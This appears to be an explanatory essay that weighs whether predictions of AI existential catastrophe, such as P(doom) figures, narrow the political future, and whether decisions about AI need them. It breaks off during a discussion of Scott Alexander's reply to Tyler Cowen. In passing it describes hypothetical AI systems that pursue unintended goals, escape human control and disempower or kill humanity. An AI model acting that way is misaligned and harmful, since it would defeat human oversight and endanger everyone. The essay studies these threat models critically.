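# Does predicting an AI catastrophe close off the future, and is prediction needed to act?

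## What "existential catastrophe", "prediction" and "open future" mean

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. Critics of such predictions, including Bill Benzon in the blog post *Prediction as a way of foreclosing the future* (2022), argue that the predictions narrow what people will imagine and try, whether or not they come true.

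"Alignment" means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Hubinger's estimate reflects the fear that companies will build systems that outperform people at nearly everything, pursue goals that nobody meant to give them, and escape human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that such systems need not be conscious or hostile. It also considers disasters caused by people who misuse AI, careless organisations, and competition that pushes unsafe systems into use. Benzon's objection, which draws on an article by the media scholar Sun-ha Hong, does not depend on how dangerous AI is, so someone could accept Hubinger's estimate and still wish he had not made it public.

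### Existential catastrophe

*Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), introduced the concept of existential risk and defined it as a risk where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Only one of his four types of disaster, the "bang", is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", humanity survives but permanently loses its chance to develop into something more. In a "shriek", it develops, but only into a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a later civilisation gradually loses the things that people value.

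In *The precipice* (2020), Toby Ord shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He wrote that losing that potential means getting "locked into a bad set of futures". The term "lock-in" comes from this idea and refers to an arrangement of power or values that later generations cannot undo.

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) use an example to show why the concept should cover more than extinction. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, watches everyone, and leaves no chance of rebellion. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano ruins the harvests and the last people die. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe happens at the eruption, even though most of the damage was done long before. Under Bostrom's definition, it happens when the regime takes power.

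Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change one detail and give humanity a slight chance of escape. Under Bostrom's definition, it is now unclear whether the regime is an existential catastrophe, because the loss may not be permanent. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the worth of each possible future weighted by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a free future is worth 100 and was certain before the regime arrived, that life under the regime is worth nothing, and that the chance of escape is 5%. The regime's arrival cuts expected value from 100 to 5. If the last way out later closes, expected value falls from 5 to 0, and that is a second catastrophe. Applying this definition requires probabilities, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective ones, which are harder to obtain than a person's best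 guess. Anyone who adopts it has therefore partly accepted the view that thinking about catastrophe requires estimation.

For this dispute, "existential catastrophe" is better defined broadly, as human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Many writers mean something narrower. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI. The broad meaning makes the evidence harder to assess, because the outcomes it covers have different causes. Anyone who argues that humanity would go extinct has to explain why none of its many scattered populations would survive. Permanent disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki describe it, could happen gradually as people delegated authority to machines while staying alive and prosperous. Anyone who argues that this would happen has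 to explain why nobody could take the authority back.

The definitions that refer to potential all include the idea of an open future. In a 2019 talk, Ord said that a collapse without recovery would shrink the "vast realm of futures currently open to us" to a few meagre options, and that extinction "would foreclose our future". Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains in a footnote that Ord pictures a set of open futures and treats humanity's potential as some function of that set, but deliberately leaves the function unspecified. Benzon also uses the verb "foreclose". People who warn of an AI catastrophe and people who object to the warnings both think they are defending an open future.

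### Predictions, forecasts, scenarios and conditional warnings

A prediction is any statement about what will happen, with or without a number. President Trump made one when he said AI killing people "won't happen". A critic who objects to all prediction must therefore object to reassurances like his too.

A forecast adds a probability and a date. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, credits the psychologist Philip Tetlock with the method of tying a statement to something measurable, setting a deadline, and waiting. Harford's example is the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Those are proper forecasts, though the event falls well short of extinction. Harford notes that waiting doesn't work for extinction itself, because nobody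 would be left to check. The project therefore also covers much smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths, which people can observe and learn from.

A scenario is a worked-out story of one possible course of events. In a short one from Bostrom's 2002 paper, people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom ranked his scenarios roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, but he gave this one no probability and offered the ranking mainly to start a discussion. The story shows how a harmless goal could end in disaster, but not how likely that is. Sienicki and Sienicki trace many such pathways and decline to estimate the probability of extinction.

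A conditional warning is a claim that an outcome will follow, or is likely to, if people do or fail to do a specific thing. The best-known AI example is a book title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, where "it" is superintelligence. The title does not predict whether anyone will build it.

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People in the AI industry have long used the term among themselves, and in October 2026 Harford described it as "suddenly mainstream". Figures differ in what they cover. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) takes "doom" to mean extinction, which fits Hubinger's wording. The time frame also varies. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which most readers would take to run to about 2036, but Shendruk restates it as 2030.

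There is a less obvious ambiguity, and it bears directly on whether prediction closes the future. Suppose that only superintelligence could bring the catastrophe about. Then

P(doom) = P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe, if someone builds it).

Suppose two people agree with the warning in the book title and put the second factor at 90%. One thinks it 60% likely that companies will build superintelligence by some date, which gives a P(doom) of 54%. The other expects governments to stop them and puts the chance of building at 10%, which gives 9%. They agree about how dangerous the technology is, but their figures differ because they make different guesses about what other people will choose. Unlike a conditional warning, a bare P(doom) includes such a guess, usually without the person who gives the figure stating it.

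### Who was predicting catastrophe in 2026

Hubinger's post drew attention partly because his employer builds the systems he was warning about. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, was more hesitant. In a BBC interview that Harford reports, he called a P(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford mentions no deadline, so the figure is a prediction with a probability but not quite a forecast.

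Soares went much further in October. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies alignment. When an interviewer asked whether humans might be gone in ten years, he put the chance that "we don't have a decade" at more than 50%, according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. He also said that he had paid nothing into his retirement account for about a decade. His expectations have clearly changed his own plans, but his example doesn't show how the forecast affects other people's plans.

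The tabloid RadarOnline reported in *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told a conference in India on 23 October that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years. According to the report, he also said that the outcome would depend on how AI development proceeds from here. So he, at least, saw no conflict between giving a high probability of catastrophe and saying that people could still prevent it.

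The spread from about 10% to over 50% is wide for people who know the field. People also disagree about how reliable these figures are as forecasts.

### Three senses of "open future"

In the logical sense, the future is open if no fact yet settles what will happen. The problem goes back to Aristotle, who asked whether "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is true or false today. Put AI in place of the ships and take the sentence "AI will destroy humanity by 2100". The argument that worried Aristotle then runs as follows:

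1. The sentence is either true or false today.
2. If it is true today, the destruction of humanity is already necessary.
3. If it is false today, the destruction of humanity is already impossible.
4. So it is either necessary or impossible, and nobody has anything left to decide.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Aristotle rejected step 1. Loss (2019), in *The Open Future*, uses the name Ockhamists, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, for others who keep step 1. They can deny that being true today makes a sentence necessary, since it may be true simply because of what people will later freely do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* also describes an intermediate position, supervaluationism, on which a sentence about the future is true only if it holds in every course of events still possible, and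 false only if it fails in all of them. As long as both outcomes remain possible, "AI will destroy humanity by 2100" is then neither true nor false, but "either it will or it won't" is already true.

People can argue about AI policy without settling any of this. Andrea Iacona concludes in the encyclopedia entry that the most natural readings of "the future is open" (that there are alternatives, that nothing determines the outcome, that people's actions affect it) are compatible with any of the standard answers to Aristotle's puzzle.

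In the epistemic sense, the future is open if nobody knows what will happen, even if only one outcome is possible. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but the outcome was still open in the epistemic sense. Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk at the time because he defines risk by the best estimate people can make with what they know. A P(doom) figure is usually an estimate of this kind, and someone can give one without a view on whether the facts are already settled.

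In the political sense, the future is open if people can still choose and see that they can. In *Just Out of Our Reach*, the historian Jenny Andersson (2024) distinguishes knowing too little about the future from knowing a great deal but lacking the will or capacity to act, and she thinks the second problem is far more common. She grants that people can still influence whatever has not yet happened to some extent, but adds that no one person can change large structures, which may respond only to collective action. She also distrusts the phrase "the future is always open", which in her account became a principle in post-war liberal and neoliberal circles whose members then did much to close off alternatives to the market.

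The German historian Reinhart Koselleck is the standard guide to the history of the political sense. In essays from the 1960s and 1970s, collected as *Futures Past*, he argued that Christians until well into the sixteenth century constantly expected the end of the world, which kept being put off. Between about 1500 and 1800, people came to see the future as unknown and as something they could improve by their own efforts, and "progress" took on its modern meaning. In *Historical futures*, Simon and Tamm (2021) doubt that his scheme still fits. They argue that prospects such as machine superintelligence no longer grow out of past experience as progress did, so the past offers little guide to them.

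### Which sense each claim depends on

The charge that predicting catastrophe closes the future makes most sense as a political claim, and it mainly concerns the second half of that definition. A prediction doesn't change what is physically possible. If it does harm, it does so by persuading people that they have less to decide than they really do. Ord's catastrophes concern the first half, because they destroy the options themselves. This is a large difference, since discouragement, unlike extinction, can be reversed. A critic who wants to treat the two as equally serious would have to show that discouragement leads to something irreversible, for instance by letting a few companies lock in a future that others might have resisted.

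Those who say that decisions need predictions assume that the future is moderately open in the epistemic sense, meaning that people know too little to be certain but enough to make a useful estimate. They also assume that people can affect the result, since otherwise there would be nothing to decide. The question of whether anyone can forecast AI catastrophe well enough concerns only this epistemic sense.

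Those who favor acting without prediction usually assume deep uncertainty, meaning that people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. One tool for acting under deep uncertainty is the precautionary principle, the rule that a serious threat can justify protective action before anyone has established how likely it is. Another is the if-then commitment, a promise to take a specified measure if a specified danger sign appears.

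The proposal to foretell catastrophe so that it does not happen depends on a prediction's ability to alter events. A self-fulfilling prediction becomes more likely to come true because someone made it, and a self-defeating one becomes less likely to. This raises a puzzle about the logical sense of an open future. If the prophecy was true when the prophet spoke, it seems nobody could have averted the disaster, and if it was false, it seems nobody had reason to listen. Iacona's distinction between affecting the future and changing it resolves part of the puzzle, since people who prevent a disaster affect what happens without replacing one settled future with another. A conditional warning avoids the rest, because "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" can be true, and believed, in a world where nobody builds it.

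## The case that predicting AI catastrophe closes off the future

Critics have offered four explanations of how predictions of AI catastrophe close off the future, which people often confuse: that the predictions give their makers an authority nobody has checked, that they turn a possibility into a certainty, that they are commands presented as forecasts, and that they substitute calculation for politics. Most of these arguments began as criticisms of something else, usually the promises of technology enthusiasts, and they may not work against warnings.

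### Authority borrowed from the future

People have predicted the arrival of thinking machines since the 1960s and have suffered surprisingly little for being wrong. Hong (2022) offers an explanation in passages from *Predictions Without Futures* that Bill Benzon quotes in *Prediction as a way of foreclosing the future*. Hong recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, promised truly intelligent machines by the 1970s, and that Elon Musk more recently claimed that brain implants from his company Neuralink could remove the need for speech within five to ten years. Hong thinks such statements are closer to rituals than to serious claims about dates, and that speakers use them to borrow "legitimacy and plausibility from the future" for something they want to do now, such as raise money.

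Hong describes the future as an "epistemic black market", where people can trade claims that would fail the usual checks. People can test whether a car drives itself safely today, but they can't yet test a claim that it will do so in two years, and in the meantime that claim can attract investment. Hong also uses the term "cosmogram", from the historian of science John Tresch, for a shared picture of the world that shows how facts and values fit together. A cosmogram contains no definite claim that evidence could refute. People who disagree about what counts as intelligence, or as a robot, can still share the belief that technology will lift humanity beyond its present limits. Predicting intelligent robots by a particular year renews this belief whether or not the robots are built by then.

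A shared picture of the future closes off the future through what it leaves out. If people see AI as the answer to every social problem, then social problems look like things to calculate and control, and existing inequality seems less pressing because they expect a breakthrough to make it irrelevant soon. Hong (2021), in *Technofutures in Stasis*, compares the public to people in a waiting room who look through the keyhole at a wonderful future and never get in. The article's main case is Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, who promised a world of computers so unobtrusive that people would forget they were using them. In his 1990 proposal to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, he gave December 1993 as the end date and wrote, "This work ends, the future begins." In 1994 he applied again with the same words and moved the date to December 1997.

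Weiser's fame grew during those years, so his proposals are good evidence that a prediction can miss its date without much harm to anyone. They are weaker evidence that predictions close off the future, because Hong grants that this line of research eventually produced many inventions, and nobody knows what other offices or homes people would have imagined if Weiser had kept quiet.

Hong writes mainly about promises, and Benzon extended the argument to an AI apocalypse. Benzon concedes that a prediction of extinction is hardly optimistic, but says it still affirms the power of the technology, and he regards the whole activity as a kind of theatre. He also sees why it might bring people together, since nearly everyone can agree that they don't want humanity to die out, even if they would struggle to agree on how AI should change society.

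Some warnings do fit Hong's account. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* discusses an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that listed rogue AI systems and the use of AI for mass destruction among the dangers ahead. Seventeen days after he published it, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, which the article says was no coincidence. The timing doesn't establish that, because investors usually take longer than seventeen days to arrange a deal of that size, and they could also look at the company's sales. But Hong only has to show that a warning makes the product sound powerful, and that people who believe the warning may decide that a careful company should be the one to build it.

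The argument fits Nate Soares much less well, because his nonprofit sells no AI and he wants companies to stop. Hong's promises also encourage people to wait for a problem to solve itself, while someone who believes that extinction is coming has every reason not to wait. But the argument about testing does extend to catastrophe. If someone predicts catastrophe by 2036 and it hasn't happened by 2037, they can move the date, as Weiser did, or say that the warning worked, whereas someone who promised flying cars can only move the date.

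Benzon's point about agreement conflicts with his own title. If warnings of extinction give people who agree on little else something to do together, they make collective action easier, and Andersson thinks large structures may respond only to collective action. In the political sense, this would open the future. But the agreement may be shallower than it looks. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, points out that Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers a failure to reach technological maturity. A fair and sustainable society that lasted indefinitely without much new technology would then belong in the same class as a nuclear holocaust. Many people would be glad to live in that society. They agree with Bostrom about extinction but not about what else counts as an existential catastrophe, and the shared term hides this disagreement, much as a cosmogram would. A forecaster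 can avoid this problem by predicting deaths instead of lost potential.

### From "if" to "when"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann was worried about nanotechnology and human enhancement when he described what he called the "foreshortening of the conditional". His example in *If and Then* (2007) is research on ageing. If people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Some enthusiasts conclude from this that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder. They drop the "if" and assert a duty to support the research, although nobody has produced new evidence that it will succeed.

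One of his other examples concerns AI: if machines come to act more and more on their own, then we need to change criminal law so that courts can hold them responsible. A version for AI catastrophe might go like this:

1. If someone built a superintelligence that nobody could control, it could kill everyone.
2. So humanity is facing death by superintelligence.
3. So other problems should give way to this one.

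The first line leaves open whether anybody can build such a thing or will choose to. Someone who goes from the first line to the second treats both as certain, usually without noticing.

This is the most direct of the four routes to closure in the political sense. Nordmann quotes a *Guardian* headline, "There is no stop-button in the race of human re-engineering", and complains that the article treats technology as a force of nature when its development depends on what societies fund and adopt. Readers who accept the headline will not consider refusing the technology, even if nothing else prevents them. *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about his paper, describes how this process reinforces itself, as calls for early ethical debate make a possible future look likely before anyone has rigorously tested how likely it is.

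Nordmann objects to only some conditionals about the future. In a footnote, he finds one acceptable: if warming continues, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. He accepts it because it led people to ask whether the trend would continue and whether they could stop it. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" can be acceptable for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares want readers to ask how to prevent the building, so they can hardly be treating it as inevitable. Giving a probability can also keep a catastrophe hypothetical, as Hubinger's figure of just over 10% leaves an almost 90% chance of some other outcome.

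In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of advanced AI models. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a review of the academic literature on AI catastrophe, quote a description of the bill's target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". They also cite critics who think that such bills steer policy towards speculative threats, an objection that sounds just like Nordmann's. But the bill's duties would have applied only to developers whose models passed a threshold of computing power and cost, so it would have required nothing if nobody trained such a model. A law can stay conditional in a way that a speech about looming extinction may not. The governor vetoed the bill, so this warning did not bind California to one future.

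The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008 with a defence of speculative ethics. She rejected the idea that ethicists should keep to plausible scenarios, partly because cost-benefit analysis recommends preparing for even a very unlikely outcome if it would be harmful enough. Suppose a city faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a flood that would cost $50 billion. The expected loss is $50 million a year, so it would be reasonable to spend up to that amount each year to remove the danger, even though most people would never see the flood.

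Roache's argument defends thinking about unlikely catastrophes, but it doesn't defend dropping the "if" and treating them as certain, because the calculation depends on multiplying the harm by its one-in-a-thousand probability. It also requires a way to estimate that probability. A city can estimate its flood risk from past records. Nordmann distinguishes what no law of nature forbids from what people can actually build, and he could reply that for his examples nobody knew whether the probability was even above zero.

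His examples have aged unevenly. Companies now sell AI agents that act on their users' behalf, and lawyers routinely deal with who is responsible for what those agents do. Immortality is as far off as it was. A reader in 2007 could not have predicted this difference from how incredible the two sounded, which matters for anyone applying his standard today.

### Predictions as orders

In her book *Prophecy* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz claims that many predictions are closer to orders than to descriptions, even though they are phrased as descriptions. She explains this in a podcast interview, Speaking Out of Place's *The Fight for the Future*, using J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts. Austin pointed out that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them. An official who pronounces two people married has married them, and a parent who tells a child to clean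 a room has given an order. In Véliz's view, a technology executive who says that everyone will soon use AI for everything is telling people to use it, and preferably to buy his company's product. People who accept the statement as fact are obeying him, and by obeying they make it true.

She advises treating unwanted predictions as invitations to defiance. Warburton's *When tech bros predict the future boo loudly* describes an audience that did so. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told graduating students at the University of Arizona that AI would become part of how work is done, whatever path they chose, and they booed him.

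Véliz accepts some kinds of prediction. In *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), another interview, she says that she looks at her weather app every day. Forecasts don't change the weather, but predictions about people can change what people do. A student may do worse after hearing a teacher predict failure, and investors may flee a country after an agency predicts that it will go bankrupt. So a prediction about things can simply be an attempt to know what will happen, while a prediction about people is often an attempt to influence them. Weather forecasters also have a track record, so users have reason to trust an app if it rains on about 60% of the days for which it gave a 60% chance.

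She also warns that probabilities may help less than Nordmann's reader might hope, because the people who use them can ignore the uncertainty. For example, a data broker may sell an estimate that a man is 70% likely to smoke, and an insurer who buys it may charge him as a smoker because that is more profitable than charging him based on the 70% estimate. A headline could likewise leave out the uncertainty in a P(doom) of 10% that a researcher posted.

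In Véliz's terms, a prediction of AI catastrophe is partly about people and partly about things. Whether anyone builds superintelligence depends on executives, investors and governments, all of whom read predictions. Whether a given system would escape control once switched on is closer to a question about a thing, though it depends partly on how much safety work people did beforehand. Forecasters of extinction also can't build up a track record as the weather app can. By Véliz's standards, we should be suspicious of such a prediction.

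It is less clear what a prediction of AI catastrophe orders people to do. When Soares says "we don't have a decade," he means that people should stop building the technology. The head of an AI company might say something similar to mean that careful people should build it first and that investors should pay for it. Because the words are nearly the same, a listener has to infer the order from the speaker's position and interests. Véliz's executive wants people to comply with his prediction, while a person who predicts extinction in order to prevent it wants the prediction to fail. Oxford University's *From Ancient Oracles to AI* lists among the book's claims that predictions about humans tend to be self-fulfilling, but *Prophecy and Prediction*, the description of a third interview, adds that they can be self-defeating. Véliz's theory therefore allows for a warning that works by provoking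 defiance, and it gives no reason to think that such a warning narrows anyone's choices.

Her account of fear gives a stronger argument that prediction closes off the future. She told McBrien and colleagues that frightened people ask prophets to tell them what to do, and so give their power away. Her example is the late Roman republic, where astrologers began to predict the coming of an emperor and people who believed them gave up on the republic they were supposed to defend. Similarly, people who expected AI to cause extinction might give a government or a few companies exceptional control and never get it back, which is the kind of lock-in the critics' argument requires. The Roman example is weak evidence, though, because ambitious generals had been fighting over the republic for decades and it's hard to say how much difference the astrologers made.

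Véliz also objected, on Speaking Out of Place, that people discuss bias, the future of jobs and existential risk "as if they were all on the same footing", and so miss what causes what. She thinks AI's other problems stem from mass surveillance and from the use of the resulting data to make predictions for profit. That account of the causes does not imply that catastrophe is unlikely, or that everyone who warns of it is giving orders. It also seems wrong for the danger that worries alignment researchers, because a powerful system with the wrong goals would be dangerous even if its makers had obtained all their data with consent.

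Martin Cohen raises a broader objection in *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a review of Véliz's book in The Philosopher. Véliz holds that even sincere predictions can become moves for power, and that prophets lose their influence over people who do not want worldly power. Cohen asks about charities that try to save indigenous peoples from extermination, and about conservationists who struggle with governments. They have to care about possible futures, and they want power to change them. If their forecasts count as power moves, the label does little to help us decide whether to listen, because we would still want to know whether the people in question face extermination.

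### Numbers in place of politics

"We use numbers when we don't trust people", Véliz told McBrien and colleagues. She traces the growth of statistics partly to officials who needed to justify their decisions without divine right or votes. Bareis and colleagues see something similar in academic writing about AI catastrophe. On 27 September 2024 they searched two scholarly databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for work that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". They found 233 items and narrowed them to 81 papers by removing duplicates, screening mainly by abstract, and then reading more closely. At least two of the three authors read each of the 81 for its definition of AI, its treatment of time and probability, and its discussion of the economic and political conditions in which AI develops.

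Probability calculations were very widespread. Several papers cite a survey in which experts on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. One author estimates a 5% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of task, within a few years. Another paper suggests that a design based on language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures create an air of objectivity and turn authors into "experts" who appear able to calculate the future. They also argue, much as Véliz does, that anyone who says a measure would cut the risk by a certain percentage is implicitly telling people to take it.

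But these examples don't all push readers in the same direction. The 0.05% estimate is reassuring, and someone who acted on it might well build more AI. The most sweeping claim the review quotes has no percentage. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and putting a 5% probability on that claim would make it more modest.

The finding on social context more strongly supports the case that prediction closes off the future. Almost none of the papers discussed investment, access to chips, ownership of data centres, regulation or international politics. They tended to treat AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. The omitted conditions are where people can intervene. A reader told only that machines will pass some threshold doesn't learn who is funding that progress or who could stop funding it. The review found a few exceptions.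 David Thorstad argues that shortages of resources and the laws of physics will slow any runaway growth in AI. Leggett compares an uncontrollable AI to the corporate market, which he thinks already manipulates people better than any human could.

Bareis and colleagues turn their findings into questions, under five headings, for testing claims about AI catastrophe. Does a claim's author infer real-world progress from games and benchmarks, or describe machines in human terms? Does the author slip from AI to AGI, and what would count as proof that AGI had arrived? Does the author present the risk as calculable, and in what tone? Does the author address ownership, infrastructure and regulation? Does the author or their organisation have a personal, financial or political interest in attracting attention to AI?

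Hubinger's estimate would raise several of these concerns. He works for a company that benefits from attention to AI, he treats the risk as something he can quantify, and his estimate leaves out who owns the data centres. But working through the whole list of questions would not show whether 10% was too high. The questions show where a claim needs support. Bareis and colleagues wrote them with warnings in mind, but the questions would be just as useful against a chip company that announced there was nothing to worry about.

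The review's method limits what it can show. Its search dates from September 2024, so it misses the warnings of 2025 and 2026, including *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The authors acknowledge that critical scholars seem to publish outside the two databases they searched. Some of the more careful people on the other side do too. Such a search tends to miss work like Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which considers the incentives to build and deploy dangerous systems as separate steps. The selection rule may also have shaped the result. The authors kept only papers that focus mainly on existential risk, which would have excluded a study of chip supply or corporate power with a few pages on catastrophe, and one would expect to find the social context in such studies. They also report most patterns in phrases such as "very widespread" and "almost no contribution", without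 counts, so readers cannot tell whether a pattern covers thirty papers or seventy.

Their conclusion goes well beyond this evidence. They say predictions of AI catastrophe are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones, than to plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise. But they studied how papers argue, and a badly argued paper can have a true conclusion. They also say such futures can't be proven or disproven, which should make them as cautious about dismissing the worry as about endorsing it.

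### Objections from historians of the future

Hong's 2022 article appeared in a series on "historical futures" in the journal *History and Theory*. The series ended with Simon and Tamm's *The Opening of Historical Futures* (2024), which calls the closure of the future a persisting myth. They argue that societies advance many different futures through what they do and say, and that the future is not closed as long as these futures compete.

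The continuing disagreement about AI suggests that predictions of doom have not closed off the future. Trump says that AI killing people won't happen, Soares doubts that humanity has a decade left, and Bareis and colleagues want the discussion to turn to other subjects.

One possible answer is Hong's comparison of visions of technology to a random number generator that draws on a very small pool. New combinations keep appearing, but the pool never grows. Someone who predicts that superintelligence will cure every disease and someone who predicts that it will kill everyone may be telling the same story with different endings, since in both superintelligence arrives and everything depends on it. Counting the futures under discussion would not reveal this similarity. Yet people who predict catastrophe have done much to publicise at least one future outside the pool, in which people decide not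 to build superintelligence. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to pause the training of AI systems for six months and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation.

Andersson objects to asking whether the future is open or closed. She thinks the contrast is false or at least unproductive, because what looks open or closed depends on when people live and how they see the world. She also notes that the ideas of an open and a closed future benefit different parts of the political spectrum. AI companies can use both ideas, saying that the future is open when they argue against regulation and that the spread of AI is inevitable when they are looking for customers.

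Her account of the Cold War contains a good counterexample to the claim that predicting catastrophe shrinks the imagination. After 1945, a number of thinkers who took the threat of atomic destruction seriously went looking for alternatives, and developed what became futures studies. They believed that saving the future called for every kind of ingenuity, and they drew on calculation, storytelling, law, activism and journalism. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought there was no time left for hope, and replaced it with a duty to think through the distant consequences of technology and to do no harm. One episode cannot show that predicting catastrophe usually leads people to look for alternatives. The bomb was also easier to believe in than superintelligence, since people had seen photographs of Hiroshima.

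Talk of catastrophe might also weaken democracy. The political theorist Jonathan White, whose book *In the Long Run* Andersson reviews, argues that emergencies produce a deficit of democracy because they fix attention on the present while democratic procedures take time. This looks like a serious risk for AI, since a government that believed it had two years left might decide that it could not wait for parliament. Andersson replies that democracies have to manage emergencies, that some democratic institutions grew out of the crises between the world wars, and that problems become emergencies when people fail to deal with them in time. If she is right, an early enough warning can help avoid emergency rule, and the danger lies in warnings that come late or announce a deadline too close for ordinary politics.

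She objects, more specifically than Hong, that the usual tools of foresight do little to help people see which trends they can change. A bare P(doom) is no more help, because it includes an unstated guess about other people's choices.

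## The case that decisions about AI need predictions of risk

A government considering limits on AI can impose them now or wait, and waiting is also a decision. If it waits and the danger is real, it may lose the years in which limits would have helped, but if it acts and the danger is imaginary, it will delay new medicines for nothing. An official who prefers to wait must think that the danger is unlikely or slow to arrive, or that limits would do little about it, and these are all beliefs about the future. People who say that decisions need predictions conclude that an official who declines to state a probability of catastrophe will still act as if it were high or low.

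Some decision rules don't use probabilities, so this conclusion isn't certain. It also doesn't require officials to publish their estimates of risk. Most of Hong's and Véliz's complaints concern how predictions affect the people who hear them, so someone could accept those complaints and still want the government to keep a private estimate. That secrecy would be hard to sustain in a democracy, where citizens who pay for a precaution will want to know why.

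### Cowen's argument from radical uncertainty

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen argues for going ahead with AI even though nobody can tell where it will lead. He points out that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era had much idea of what would follow. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He thinks extinction by AI is a distant possibility, like every other future people try to imagine.

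Cowen also explains why clever people end up so worried. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so a story in which AI kills everyone is easier to tell than one in which society holds together, which is long and full of gaps. He thinks that the longer people argue, the more pessimistic they become and the more they fool themselves that the future is predictable. Cowen shares the critics' distrust of forecasts but concludes from it that "we should take the plunge".

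He anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that people can't stay on the ground. Most Americans alive today have known only American dominance and fairly slow technological change, and he expects that calm to end whatever anyone decides about AI. Since people will face radical uncertainty anyway, he argues, they may as well get something in return, such as cheap intelligence and help against other dangers. He adds that waiting could produce a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation.

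This argument is better than "nobody knows, so relax" because it compares the options. But nearly every step in it is a prediction. Cowen predicts that the calm is ending, that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, and that governments won't cooperate. He allows that people can predict the short term imperfectly, which might cover the claim about governments, but his claim about the overall balance of good and bad is the kind of long-term judgment that he says nobody can make.

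Two months later he made the argument on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk. According to the episode description that Cowen posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is "far from certain". He also challenged them to produce a mathematical model of the risk. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* links to a prediction market on whether he would agree by 15 October 2023 that someone had done so. The challenge fits badly with his earlier post, because a model would only formalize guesses if nobody can foresee what AI will do. If a model could change his mind, the uncertainty is less radical than he claimed.

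### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accused Cowen of going straight from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". He named this mistake the safe uncertainty fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). Alexander put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%, so he thought humanity would probably survive. But he said Cowen's argument would be bad even if AI never did anything wrong.

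Alexander couldn't see how Cowen inferred safety from uncertainty, so he tested three possible arguments on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

Perhaps Cowen starts from how rarely anything has threatened to kill off humanity, and wants strong evidence before he estimates a higher risk. But nobody has a record of alien starships to estimate from, and for AI people can pick whichever record suits them. If they count a hundred major inventions that humanity has survived, the risk looks close to zero. Alexander counters that more intelligent human species have repeatedly wiped out their predecessors, which makes the risk look close to 100%. The fossil record is messier than he suggests, since some of these species coexisted for very long periods, but he only needs to show that the estimate depends on which record people choose.

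Or perhaps Cowen is counting possibilities. The aliens might be missionaries, scientists, traders or any of a hundred other things, and if killers are only one item on the list, the chance of death seems to be 1%. But thinking up another hundred stories would then lower the estimate to 0.5% without making the ship any less dangerous.

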